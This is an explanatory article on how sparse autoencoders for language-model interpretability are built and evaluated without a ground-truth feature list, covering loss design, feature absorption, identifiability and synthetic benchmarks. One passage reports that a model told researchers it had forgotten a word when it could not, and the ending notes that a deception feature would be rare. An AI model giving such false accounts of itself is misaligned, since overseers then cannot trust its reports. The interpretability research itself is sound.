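# Evaluating sparse autoencoders without a ground-truth list of features

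## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its quality would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by studying its computation in parts, use SAEs to look for the properties a model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this string is a DNA sequence". Two groups independently brought the method to language models at about the same time: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, who applied it to a very small model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) then trained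 an SAE with 16 million units on OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

An SAE is hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the properties that a language model trained on ordinary text represents. Researchers therefore can't check an SAE against correct answers, as they could check a cat-versus-dog classifier against labelled photographs. They use substitutes instead, and whether a substitute is any good depends on what an SAE computes and what we mean by a good SAE.

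### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that holds what the model has computed about that token in its context so far. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each of these activations has 2,304 entries.

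In some parts of the network, each entry of the activation vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting these entries one neuron at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

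Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the explanation that SAEs build on. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which makes two claims. One is that a model's activations break down into separate properties, called features, which a researcher can understand independently of each other. The other is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the activation is a weighted sum:

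x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A feature can still be a very complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Superposition is the further idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions, where at least one neuron has to respond to more than one colour. Superposition causes interference, since an active feature looks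 like slight activity in features whose directions overlap with its own. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few of them interfere with each other at any moment.

Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a tiny network trained to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

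Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with a small calculation for a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network can predict A's token perfectly but must otherwise assign equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

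### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A long list of feature strengths generally cannot be recovered from a shorter activation vector, but it can be if almost all the strengths are zero, as work on compressed sensing has shown. Exact recovery is still computationally intractable in general, and an SAE approximates it with much less computation. Bricken and colleagues considered this partly an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model could not access with its own simple layers.

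The basic SAE has two steps and one training loss:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The input x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias vector e, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is a list of M numbers, one for each latent, with M usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds another bias vector b to give the reconstruction x̂. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i, and the columns together are the dictionary.

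In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) is the sparsity penalty, and λ is a number the researcher chooses to set how much the penalty counts. The original SAEs used the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) for S. The number of latents that fire would be a more natural choice, but it changes in jumps, so it gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the L1 norm penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones, so training pushes every value down. Training could also lower the penalty, without changing anything else, by shrinking all the values in z and lengthening the decoder directions to match. To prevent this, researchers usually hold each direction at length one.

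An invented example with three dimensions and four latents shows the trade at work. Let the decoder directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), with no bias, and let the activation be x = (3.4, 3.7, 6). Suppose latent 3 fires at 6 and latent 4 at 5. The reconstruction is

6 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 6),

which misses x by (0.4, −0.3, 0), a squared error of 0.25. Alternatively latents 1, 2 and 3 can fire at 3.4, 3.7 and 6, which reproduces x exactly but takes three latents. Charge λ for every latent that fires. With λ = 0.3 the pair costs 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 and the trio costs 0.9, so the pair is better. With λ = 0.2 the pair costs 0.65 and the trio 0.6, and the order flips. (Latents 1, 3 and 4 can also reproduce x exactly, at 0.625, 6 and 4.625, for the same price as the other trio.) Now suppose that the language model really does represent a single feature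 along (0.6, 0.8, 0), or suppose that it really represents two separate ones along the first two axes. Nothing in the loss depends on which of these is true. The value of λ settles it.

### Five kinds of SAE

The same example shows why researchers have kept changing the encoder. If each row of E equals the matching decoder direction and there is no bias, the encoder's raw values for x are 3.4, 3.7, 6 and 5. All are positive, so under ReLU all four latents fire and the reconstruction overshoots to (6.4, 7.7, 6). A bias of −3.7 on latents 1 and 2 would stop them from firing on this input, but it would also reduce their values by 3.7 on inputs where they should fire. Most newer designs avoid this problem by separating whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires.

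- A ReLU SAE lets every latent with a positive raw value fire and relies on the L1 penalty to keep the number down.
- A TopK SAE, the kind that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, keeps the K largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs get more latents than others, and uses a fixed threshold after training.
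- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged, and has a penalty on the number of latents that fire.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

In the example, a TopK encoder with K = 2 or a JumpReLU encoder with thresholds of 4 would keep latents 3 and 4 at their full values of 6 and 5.

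Several of these designs also include methods for reducing the number of dead latents, which are units that stop firing during training and never resume. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without such methods, compared with 7% in their largest SAE when they used them.

### Three standard scores

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. In the example, it is 2 for the pair and 3 for either trio. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200.

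Explained variance measures reconstruction on a scale that does not depend on how large the activations are. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0.

Loss recovered asks what the reconstruction does to the language model's predictions. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, swaps x̂ in for x at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and records the cross-entropy, which is the standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Two reference runs fix the scale: H, the cross-entropy of the untouched model, and H₀, its cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation. If H* is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place, then

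loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H).

With H = 2, H₀ = 10 and H* = 2.4, the score is 7.6 / 8, or 95%.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing an activation can damage a model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they calculated that a language model could match the cross-entropy of GPT-4 with the SAE swapped in using only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Scores from different sites are also hard to compare. The 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. But their baseline zeroed one component of a small model and left another path to the output intact, whereas Gao and colleagues zeroed the main channel through which everything in GPT-4 passes.

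A worse problem with pursuing reconstruction at low L0 is that improving these scores does not lead to the features. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE, which nobody trains in practice, would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

### What "a good SAE" can mean

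*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that people conflate when they call an SAE good. The first is that the SAE recovers the model's true features. The second is that its latents are understandable, meaning that a short description of a latent correctly predicts when it fires or what it does. The third is that its latents take part in the computation the model performs. The fourth is that the SAE helps with some task, such as classifying text or steering what the model writes.

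Any of these can hold without the others. A true feature may not be understandable. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human concepts because a network that predicts how proteins fold might have found a chemical structure that chemists have no name for. An understandable latent may not matter to the model, because activations carry patterns from the training text as well as from the model's own processing, and an SAE could pick up a readable pattern that no later layer uses. Bricken and colleagues addressed this possibility by arguing that SAE training uses no information about what happens downstream of the activation, so if turning a latent up or down changes the output as its description predicts, that is independent evidence that the model uses the pattern.

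Even a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction mixes a component that tracks a concept but has no connection to the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing along this direction carries the signal from the first component into the second, which changes the model's answer through a route the model never used before the edit. The opposite error is also possible, because deleting a latent that the model does use may change nothing if the model has a backup path.

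Usefulness can only be defined relative to a goal. A latent that tracks which language a text is in helps when making a model answer in French, but hinders a search for documents by meaning across languages.

Training does not directly optimize any of the four. For every kind of SAE in the list above, the main loss depends only on the activation, its reconstruction and the latents' values. It does not include a list of true features, a reader's judgment, next-token prediction or performance on a task. Karvonen and colleagues explain that researchers train on proxies because they have no labels for a model's internal features. Experiments have found that these proxies often yield readable latents, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the latents people want. The study used sentences with known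 concepts, each a word in a grammatical position (the subject is "actor", the verb is "see"). It compared ordinary TopK SAEs with supervised ones whose loss tied latents to those concepts. Both kinds reconstructed the activations well, but the TopK latents were worse at distinguishing sentences with a concept from sentences without it, as expected given that their training did not use concept labels.

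Bricken and colleagues had hoped for a single number to judge whether an SAE was working, like test loss in most of machine learning. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on reading latents by hand, counting how often latents fired, checking reconstruction error, and testing on toy models whose true features they had chosen themselves.

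## Why natural language has no reference list of features

A reference list for an SAE could contain the factors that produced the text, the concepts that people would name in it, or the variables that the language model computes with. A researcher who generates synthetic data knows the factors because she chose them. For ordinary text, all three lists are missing, each for a different reason. The lists would probably also differ, so researchers would have to decide which one an SAE should match.

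### Three candidates for ground truth

Nobody has recorded all the factors that produced natural text. Whoever wrote a web page had a subject, a first language, a mood, a purpose and possibly a word limit, and a reader can't work all of these out from the page. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data for their toy network because they had no ground truth for features. Even a full record of the factors would only partly help, since a model need not represent every factor behind its data. When the toy network stored only two of the five factors in its data, an SAE that found two directions would have described the network correctly while missing the other three factors.

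Some of the concepts that people would name are easier to list, but not all of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, for transit infrastructure, and for people biding their time or hiding their strength. An inventory detailed enough to include that bridge would also need a great many other landmarks, as well as people, chemicals, idioms and programming errors at the same level of detail. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the layer contains. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all, and they weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it. The number of latents in an SAE doesn't indicate the number of features either,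 because about 65% of the latents in their largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

People may also fail to think of the concept that matters. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and it responded that it had done so. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they forced this latent to twice its maximum value, the response instead included the word and a statement that the model could not forget. They wrote that they might not have predicted this latent's role. A list written beforehand could easily have left it out.

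There is also no agreed level of detail for a list of features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Dorrell (2026) recounts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that in larger SAEs several latents took its place, including one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. This is called feature splitting. Either list is a reasonable description of base64 text. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, advise a balance between latents so broad that they miss something relevant and latents so specific that they are redundant fragments. This is sensible, but checking whether an SAE has struck that balance would require the reference list.

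Researchers usually hope an SAE will find the variables that the model computes with. These need not be human concepts, even where the human concepts look obvious. Templeton and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it would represent facts such as "black has a piece here". It turned out to represent "the player whose turn it is has a piece here", so the description of the same black piece changes on every move. Scoring an SAE against the black-and-white list would have penalized it for finding the right variables. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE makes no such assumption in advance. This is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't give researchers a list of correct features to check the results against. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a researcher whose list of variables does badly can soon think of another,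 but with language it is hard to know what the alternatives are.

The problem is also circular, because researchers built SAEs to discover a model's variables but would need to know those variables already to check the result. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) conclude in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that nobody can evaluate whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts without access to those concepts. Researchers can still test a single candidate variable, for example by changing it and observing the model's output, but someone has to propose the candidate first, and even many successful tests wouldn't reveal which variables were missing from the list.

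Templeton and colleagues suspect that training often spreads a feature over several layers, since nothing forces a network to compute it in just one. They studied the residual stream partly to reduce this problem, because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers. Its activations would still lack any part of a feature that later layers contribute.

### Attempts to define a feature

Elhage and colleagues needed the word "feature" throughout their work on superposition, but they found it hard to define and offered three working definitions:

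- A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, yet all three are functions of the input.
- A feature is any property of the input that people can understand. This shuts out anything a model uses that people have no concept for, like the chemical structure in their protein-folding example.
- A feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

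"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with the last definition in mind, though it describes that definition as slightly circular and says it is probably important not to commit to one too early. The definition avoids the objections to the other two and even implies that a list exists. But to consult the list, somebody would have to train a network of unknown size and find that all its neurons were interpretable. The list would also describe that larger network, and a smaller model might not represent many of the listed features at all.

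Without a definition, researchers cannot write down a training objective that directly rewards finding features. Templeton and colleagues describe their loss, the standard one with an L1 penalty, as "only a proxy" for interpretability. They did not know how to balance its two terms or how to recognise a good balance. They had found that, at one setting of the penalty, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, but they had little confidence that this setting was the best.

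Templeton and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so should suppress strongly active latents less. Their proxy metrics improved, but the latents became less interpretable, for reasons they did not know. With the original penalty, the loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute, over the range they tested. They still considered it unclear whether a lower loss was getting them closer to what they cared about.

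### When a sparse description is unique

It may be possible to evaluate an SAE without a list. If only one sparse dictionary could reproduce a model's activations, then any SAE that reproduced them sparsely would have learned that dictionary. Mathematicians have studied when sparse solutions are unique, starting with the easier case where the dictionary is known and only the active latents have to be found.

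The classical answer uses the *spark* of a dictionary D, which is the size of the smallest set of its directions that is linearly dependent (meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others):

spark(D) = min { ‖z‖₀ : Dz = 0, z ≠ 0 },

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z. In the form given by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, the condition is that if spark(D) > 2m, then a description that uses at most m latents is unique. The proof is short. Suppose that two different codes z and z′, each with at most m nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. So some set of 2m or fewer directions is linearly dependent, which contradicts spark(D) > 2m.

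The invented example in the previous section has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The last is a weighted sum of the first two, and no two of the four are parallel, so the spark is 3. The condition therefore guarantees uniqueness only when one latent fires at a time. With two latents, the activation (3.6, 0.8, 0) has two descriptions: 3.6 of latent 1 plus 0.8 of latent 2, or 3 of latent 1 plus 1 of latent 4. Both reproduce the activation exactly and have an L0 of 2, so neither standard score can distinguish them.

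Real activations have far more dimensions. Those in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304, and any 2,305 vectors in a space of that size must be linearly dependent, so the spark of a wide dictionary there is at most 2,305. If the spark reached that limit, descriptions with up to 1,152 latents would be unique, far more than SAEs normally use. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't rule out uniqueness. But computing the spark is NP-hard, so in practice nobody can check the condition for a dictionary with thousands of directions.

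The condition also concerns exact reconstruction, but SAEs reconstruct only approximately. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so other codes could fit equally well. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when training always finds the same dictionary. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses a limited number of latents has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some share of the inputs.

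An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and no condition on the directions alone guarantees that it will learn the right one. Suppose a model represents two features along directions u and v, and they always occur together, at strengths 3 and 2. Every activation they produce is 3u + 2v. Any other pair of vectors with the same sum, or a single vector equal to that sum, would produce identical data. The sparsity penalty selects the single direction, but the data contain no evidence that it is the right answer.

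If the strengths of the two features vary independently, the activations spread over a plane, and one direction can no longer describe them. The data may still not determine the feature directions u and v. For example, if both strengths always lie between 1 and 2, the activations lie strictly inside the angle between u and v, and many other pairs of directions can produce the same activations with positive strengths. To locate u, you need inputs on which the feature along v is absent or nearly absent.

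### Animals and dogs

Features that always occur together are an extreme case. It is much more common for one feature to occur only when another does. Suppose a model represents "animal" along direction u and "dog" along a perpendicular direction v, each with strength 1 when present. Animals appear in 10% of inputs and dogs in 4%, and since every dog is an animal, "dog" never occurs without "animal". Dictionary A has two latents, one for "animal" and one for "dog", which match what the model represents. Dictionary B also has two latents, one for "animal but not dog" and one for "dog together with animal".

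| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Latents that fire in A | Latents that fire in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 90% | 0 | none | none |
| Animal, not a dog | 6% | u | animal | animal but not dog |
| Dog | 4% | u + v | animal, dog | dog together with animal |

In dictionary B, the first latent has direction u and the second has direction (u + v)/√2, which fires at √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their mean L0 values are

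A: 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

B: 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

Any positive penalty per active latent therefore makes the total loss lower for B, although A is the list that the model uses and the one that most people would write. An L1 penalty has the same effect, because the sum of the latents' values averages 0.14 for A and 0.06 + 0.04 × √2, or about 0.117, for B. B's L1 penalty is still lower if u and v aren't at a right angle, unless they point the same way, because the length of u + v is otherwise always less than the sum of their lengths. B also suits a TopK SAE, since it leaves one more of the K latents free on every dog.

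The spark condition doesn't help choose between A and B, because both dictionaries are linearly independent. Each dictionary gives every input a unique code, but the activations don't determine which dictionary to use. An ordinary SAE encoder can also compute B's codes. A latent that computes the strength along u minus the strength along v gets 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so it is inactive for dogs after the ReLU.

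B's first latent has the same direction as the "animal" latent in A, so a researcher who saw that its strongest examples were cats, horses and sheep might well label it "animal". But it would not fire on dogs. This failure is called feature absorption, and researchers have since measured it in SAEs trained on real language models.

The example depends on the strengths being fixed. If the strength of "dog" is instead 0.8 on half of the dog inputs and 1.2 on the other half, dictionary A still reconstructs perfectly. Dictionary B has to represent both kinds of dog input with one direction, which leaves an average squared error of at least about 0.02 on those inputs. With λ again as the penalty per latent, A's penalty on each dog input is λ higher than B's, while B's error is about 0.02 higher on average. A therefore has the lower loss when λ is below about 0.02, and B has the lower loss when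 λ is above it. Varying strengths provide evidence for the natural dictionary, but the researcher can override that evidence by setting λ too high, and has no independent way of knowing what is too high.

A wider dictionary can also override it. With a third latent, B could have one direction for the weak dogs and another for the strong ones. If the encoder can separate the two, this restores perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 0.10.

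Dorrell shows that both effects are general. The analysis covers an idealised problem with an L1 penalty, in which the code for each input can be anything that lowers the loss, whereas a real SAE has to compute the code in one simple step. Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum must meet, which concerns the range of values the other latents take on inputs where a given latent is off. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, it is always zero when "dog" is off. Its range there is a single point, so the condition fails unless the two latents have identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore never has a latent that fires only while another one does. It can have separate latents for each breed, or a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors.

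When an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at the activation would reproduce it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. Dorrell finds that an optimal dictionary of unlimited width has one latent for every distinct direction in which activations lie, except for activations too close to the bias to be worth encoding. The loss therefore sets no natural level of detail for language data, and widening the dictionary will keep splitting its latents.

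Dorrell also checked a trained SAE, on layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2. The 3,700 latents that fired often enough make about 14 million pairs, and none of these pairs broke the condition on text like the SAE's training text. Violations did appear on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The test looked mostly at pairs, and passing it doesn't prove that an SAE is optimal. But the result does mean that a researcher who finds no latent nested inside another learns very little about whether the language model represents "labrador" as a kind of "dog".

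Researchers can change the loss to favour hierarchies, as a Matryoshka SAE does with its nested dictionaries. In the example, an inner dictionary with only one latent reconstructs best if that latent fires on all animals. However, the latent's best direction is about 0.89u + 0.45v rather than u. This is "animal" with half as much "dog" mixed in, because 40% of the animals are dogs. The preference for broad latents now comes from the design of the SAE, just as the preference for dictionary B came from the sparsity penalty.

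### Features that are not single directions

So far every feature has been one direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need two or more dimensions. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. This definition alone would allow any function of the input, so they add a test to exclude mixtures. A multi-dimensional feature is *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent, and dog breed might be reducible because no dog has two breeds. A feature that cannot be split in either way passes the test and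 is called irreducible.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. A circle is convenient for representing days because adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a full circle, and Sunday leads back to Monday without any special rule. Their interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use them for this kind of arithmetic.

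The sparsity penalty again leads an SAE to hide this structure. Two latents could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to fire on most days. The penalty is lower if the SAE learns many latents spaced around the circle and fires one at a time. A researcher then sees a latent for Monday and a latent for Tuesday and may take them for separate features. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the correct list has seven entries or one. By the test of Engels and colleagues, seven would be correct if the model had placed the days at right angles in seven dimensions, because the days would then separate into parts that are never active together. They don't separate this way when they lie on a circle in a plane. So the number of features depends on the geometry inside the model and can't be inferred from the number of days in a week.

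These features are still linear in one sense, since the circle lies in a flat plane and the model adds that plane's contribution to the rest of the activation. Engels and colleagues accept this, and dispute only the idea that every feature is a single line. Their examples, mostly from the calendar, don't show how common multidimensional features are. Templeton and colleagues also considered it quite plausible that models hold higher-dimensional features in superposition. If they do, even a complete list of directions would be the wrong kind of list for part of what a model represents.

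### The case for a unique dictionary

Language is also much more varied than a world of animals and dogs. A large body of text contains French recipes, French contracts, English recipes and English contracts. "French" and "recipe" each occur without the other, in many combinations and at many strengths, so a dictionary that fused them would need a separate latent for every combination. Dorrell's condition supports this reasoning. If turning one of two features off leaves the full range of the other unchanged, both are stable in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them. With enough data of this kind, sparsity might determine a single dictionary.

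Nelson and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They show that two SAEs trained independently on the same activations will have nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values, apart from the order and sign of the latents, if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with only a small error.
- For the latents that fire on any two inputs taken together, the directions are close to being at right angles. (More exactly, a weighted sum of these directions must have nearly the same length as the list of weights.)
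- Each latent in a pair sometimes fires without the other.
- The strengths of the latents vary over a continuous range of combinations.

The difference between the two SAEs goes to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero with everything else fixed. The second condition is weaker than the classical ones because it applies only to combinations that occur in the data. A researcher can therefore measure it on a trained SAE, unlike the spark.

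Nelson and colleagues trained independent copies of a modified SAE on synthetic data, and the copies learned almost the same latents. They built the data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and gave the SAE a more powerful encoder and latents that could also take negative values. When they paired the latents of different copies, the average cosine similarity was 0.999, compared with 0.606 for a standard TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the modified SAE scored 0.797 and the standard one 0.813. The modified SAE had the lower reconstruction error in both cases, so better reconstruction did not bring greater agreement on real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is the training process.

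Training can fail to find a unique answer even when one exists. Wang and colleagues built a synthetic test with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time, where the spark condition holds with high probability. A standard SAE's directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. An SAE they designed to learn its latents in a fixed order, roughly from most to least frequent, reached 0.81.

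Better training could narrow that gap, but it would not fix a problem with Nelson and colleagues' third condition, which requires each latent to fire sometimes without the other. Dictionary A breaks this condition because its "dog" latent never fires without its "animal" latent, while dictionary B satisfies it because its two latents never fire together. If a language model represents "animal" and "dog" as in dictionary A, retrained SAEs could agree perfectly with one another even if they had all learned dictionary B instead. Nelson and colleagues claim only that agreement between training runs is necessary for finding the true concepts.

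## Synthetic activations with known features

A researcher who can't get a list of the features in a language model can create synthetic activations from features she chooses herself. She chooses some directions, adds a few of them together at random strengths to make each activation, and trains an SAE on the sums alone. Then she compares the SAE's decoder directions with the ones she chose.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran this test in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, made about five of them active at a time, and trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely for any penalty coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3, and it still did so with up to eight times as many latents as features. They had thought it might well reconstruct the activations using the wrong directions. If the penalty was too weak, though, the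 SAE could reconstruct well and still miss the features, so even in this favourable case they could not have chosen the penalty from reconstruction error alone.

### Scoring directions and firing

Measures of feature recovery start from the cosine similarity between a learned direction and a true one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The difficulty is deciding which learned direction to compare with which true one. Suppose that an SAE with two latents has these similarities to two true features:

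| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest matching averages the best similarity for each latent, here 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.85. But both latents matched feature A, and neither is much like feature B. One-to-one matching lets each feature count only once. Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives an average of (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60, and the opposite pairing gives 0.50. The score is the higher average, 0.60.

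Nearest matching can also start from the features, as it does in the work of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For a true feature f and decoder directions wⱼ, they define

recovery(f) = maxⱼ cos(f, wⱼ).

This gives 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so the average of 0.60 does reflect the missing feature. But the average can also be too high because it can count one latent twice. If A and B are at right angles, a latent halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the average is 0.71 even if the second latent is at right angles to both. One-to-one matching gives about 0.35.

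The average over the best one-to-one pairing is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it for L latents and N true features as

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

where the directions have length one and the sum runs over the matched pairs. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are features, the unmatched features do not count against it.

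A latent can also have the correct direction but fail to fire when it should. In the previous section's example of animals and dogs, dictionary B had a latent with a similarity of 1 to "animal" that never fired on dogs. To catch this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector of the feature nearest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The "animal" latent has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.6 because dogs are 40% of the animals, so its F1 is 0.75.

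### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier synthetic tests were too easy because they typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each activation. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the synthetic data. Nobody could know the right values of these settings for a real model.

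In the first test, all the features were equally common, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE.

The TopK SAE located the directions, so the activations contained enough information to find them. The other three SAEs were trained on the same kind of data, so they failed because of how they work or how training went. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that allowing exactly 20 latents on every input leaves training less room to find some other description. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of latents per input.

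In a second experiment, some features were much more common than others, as researchers have observed for latents in language models. The most common feature appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

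Given the feature frequencies in this synthetic data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could therefore miss the rarer half with almost no drop in explained variance. This matters if the feature a researcher is looking for is rare, which seems likely for something like deception in a model that is usually honest.

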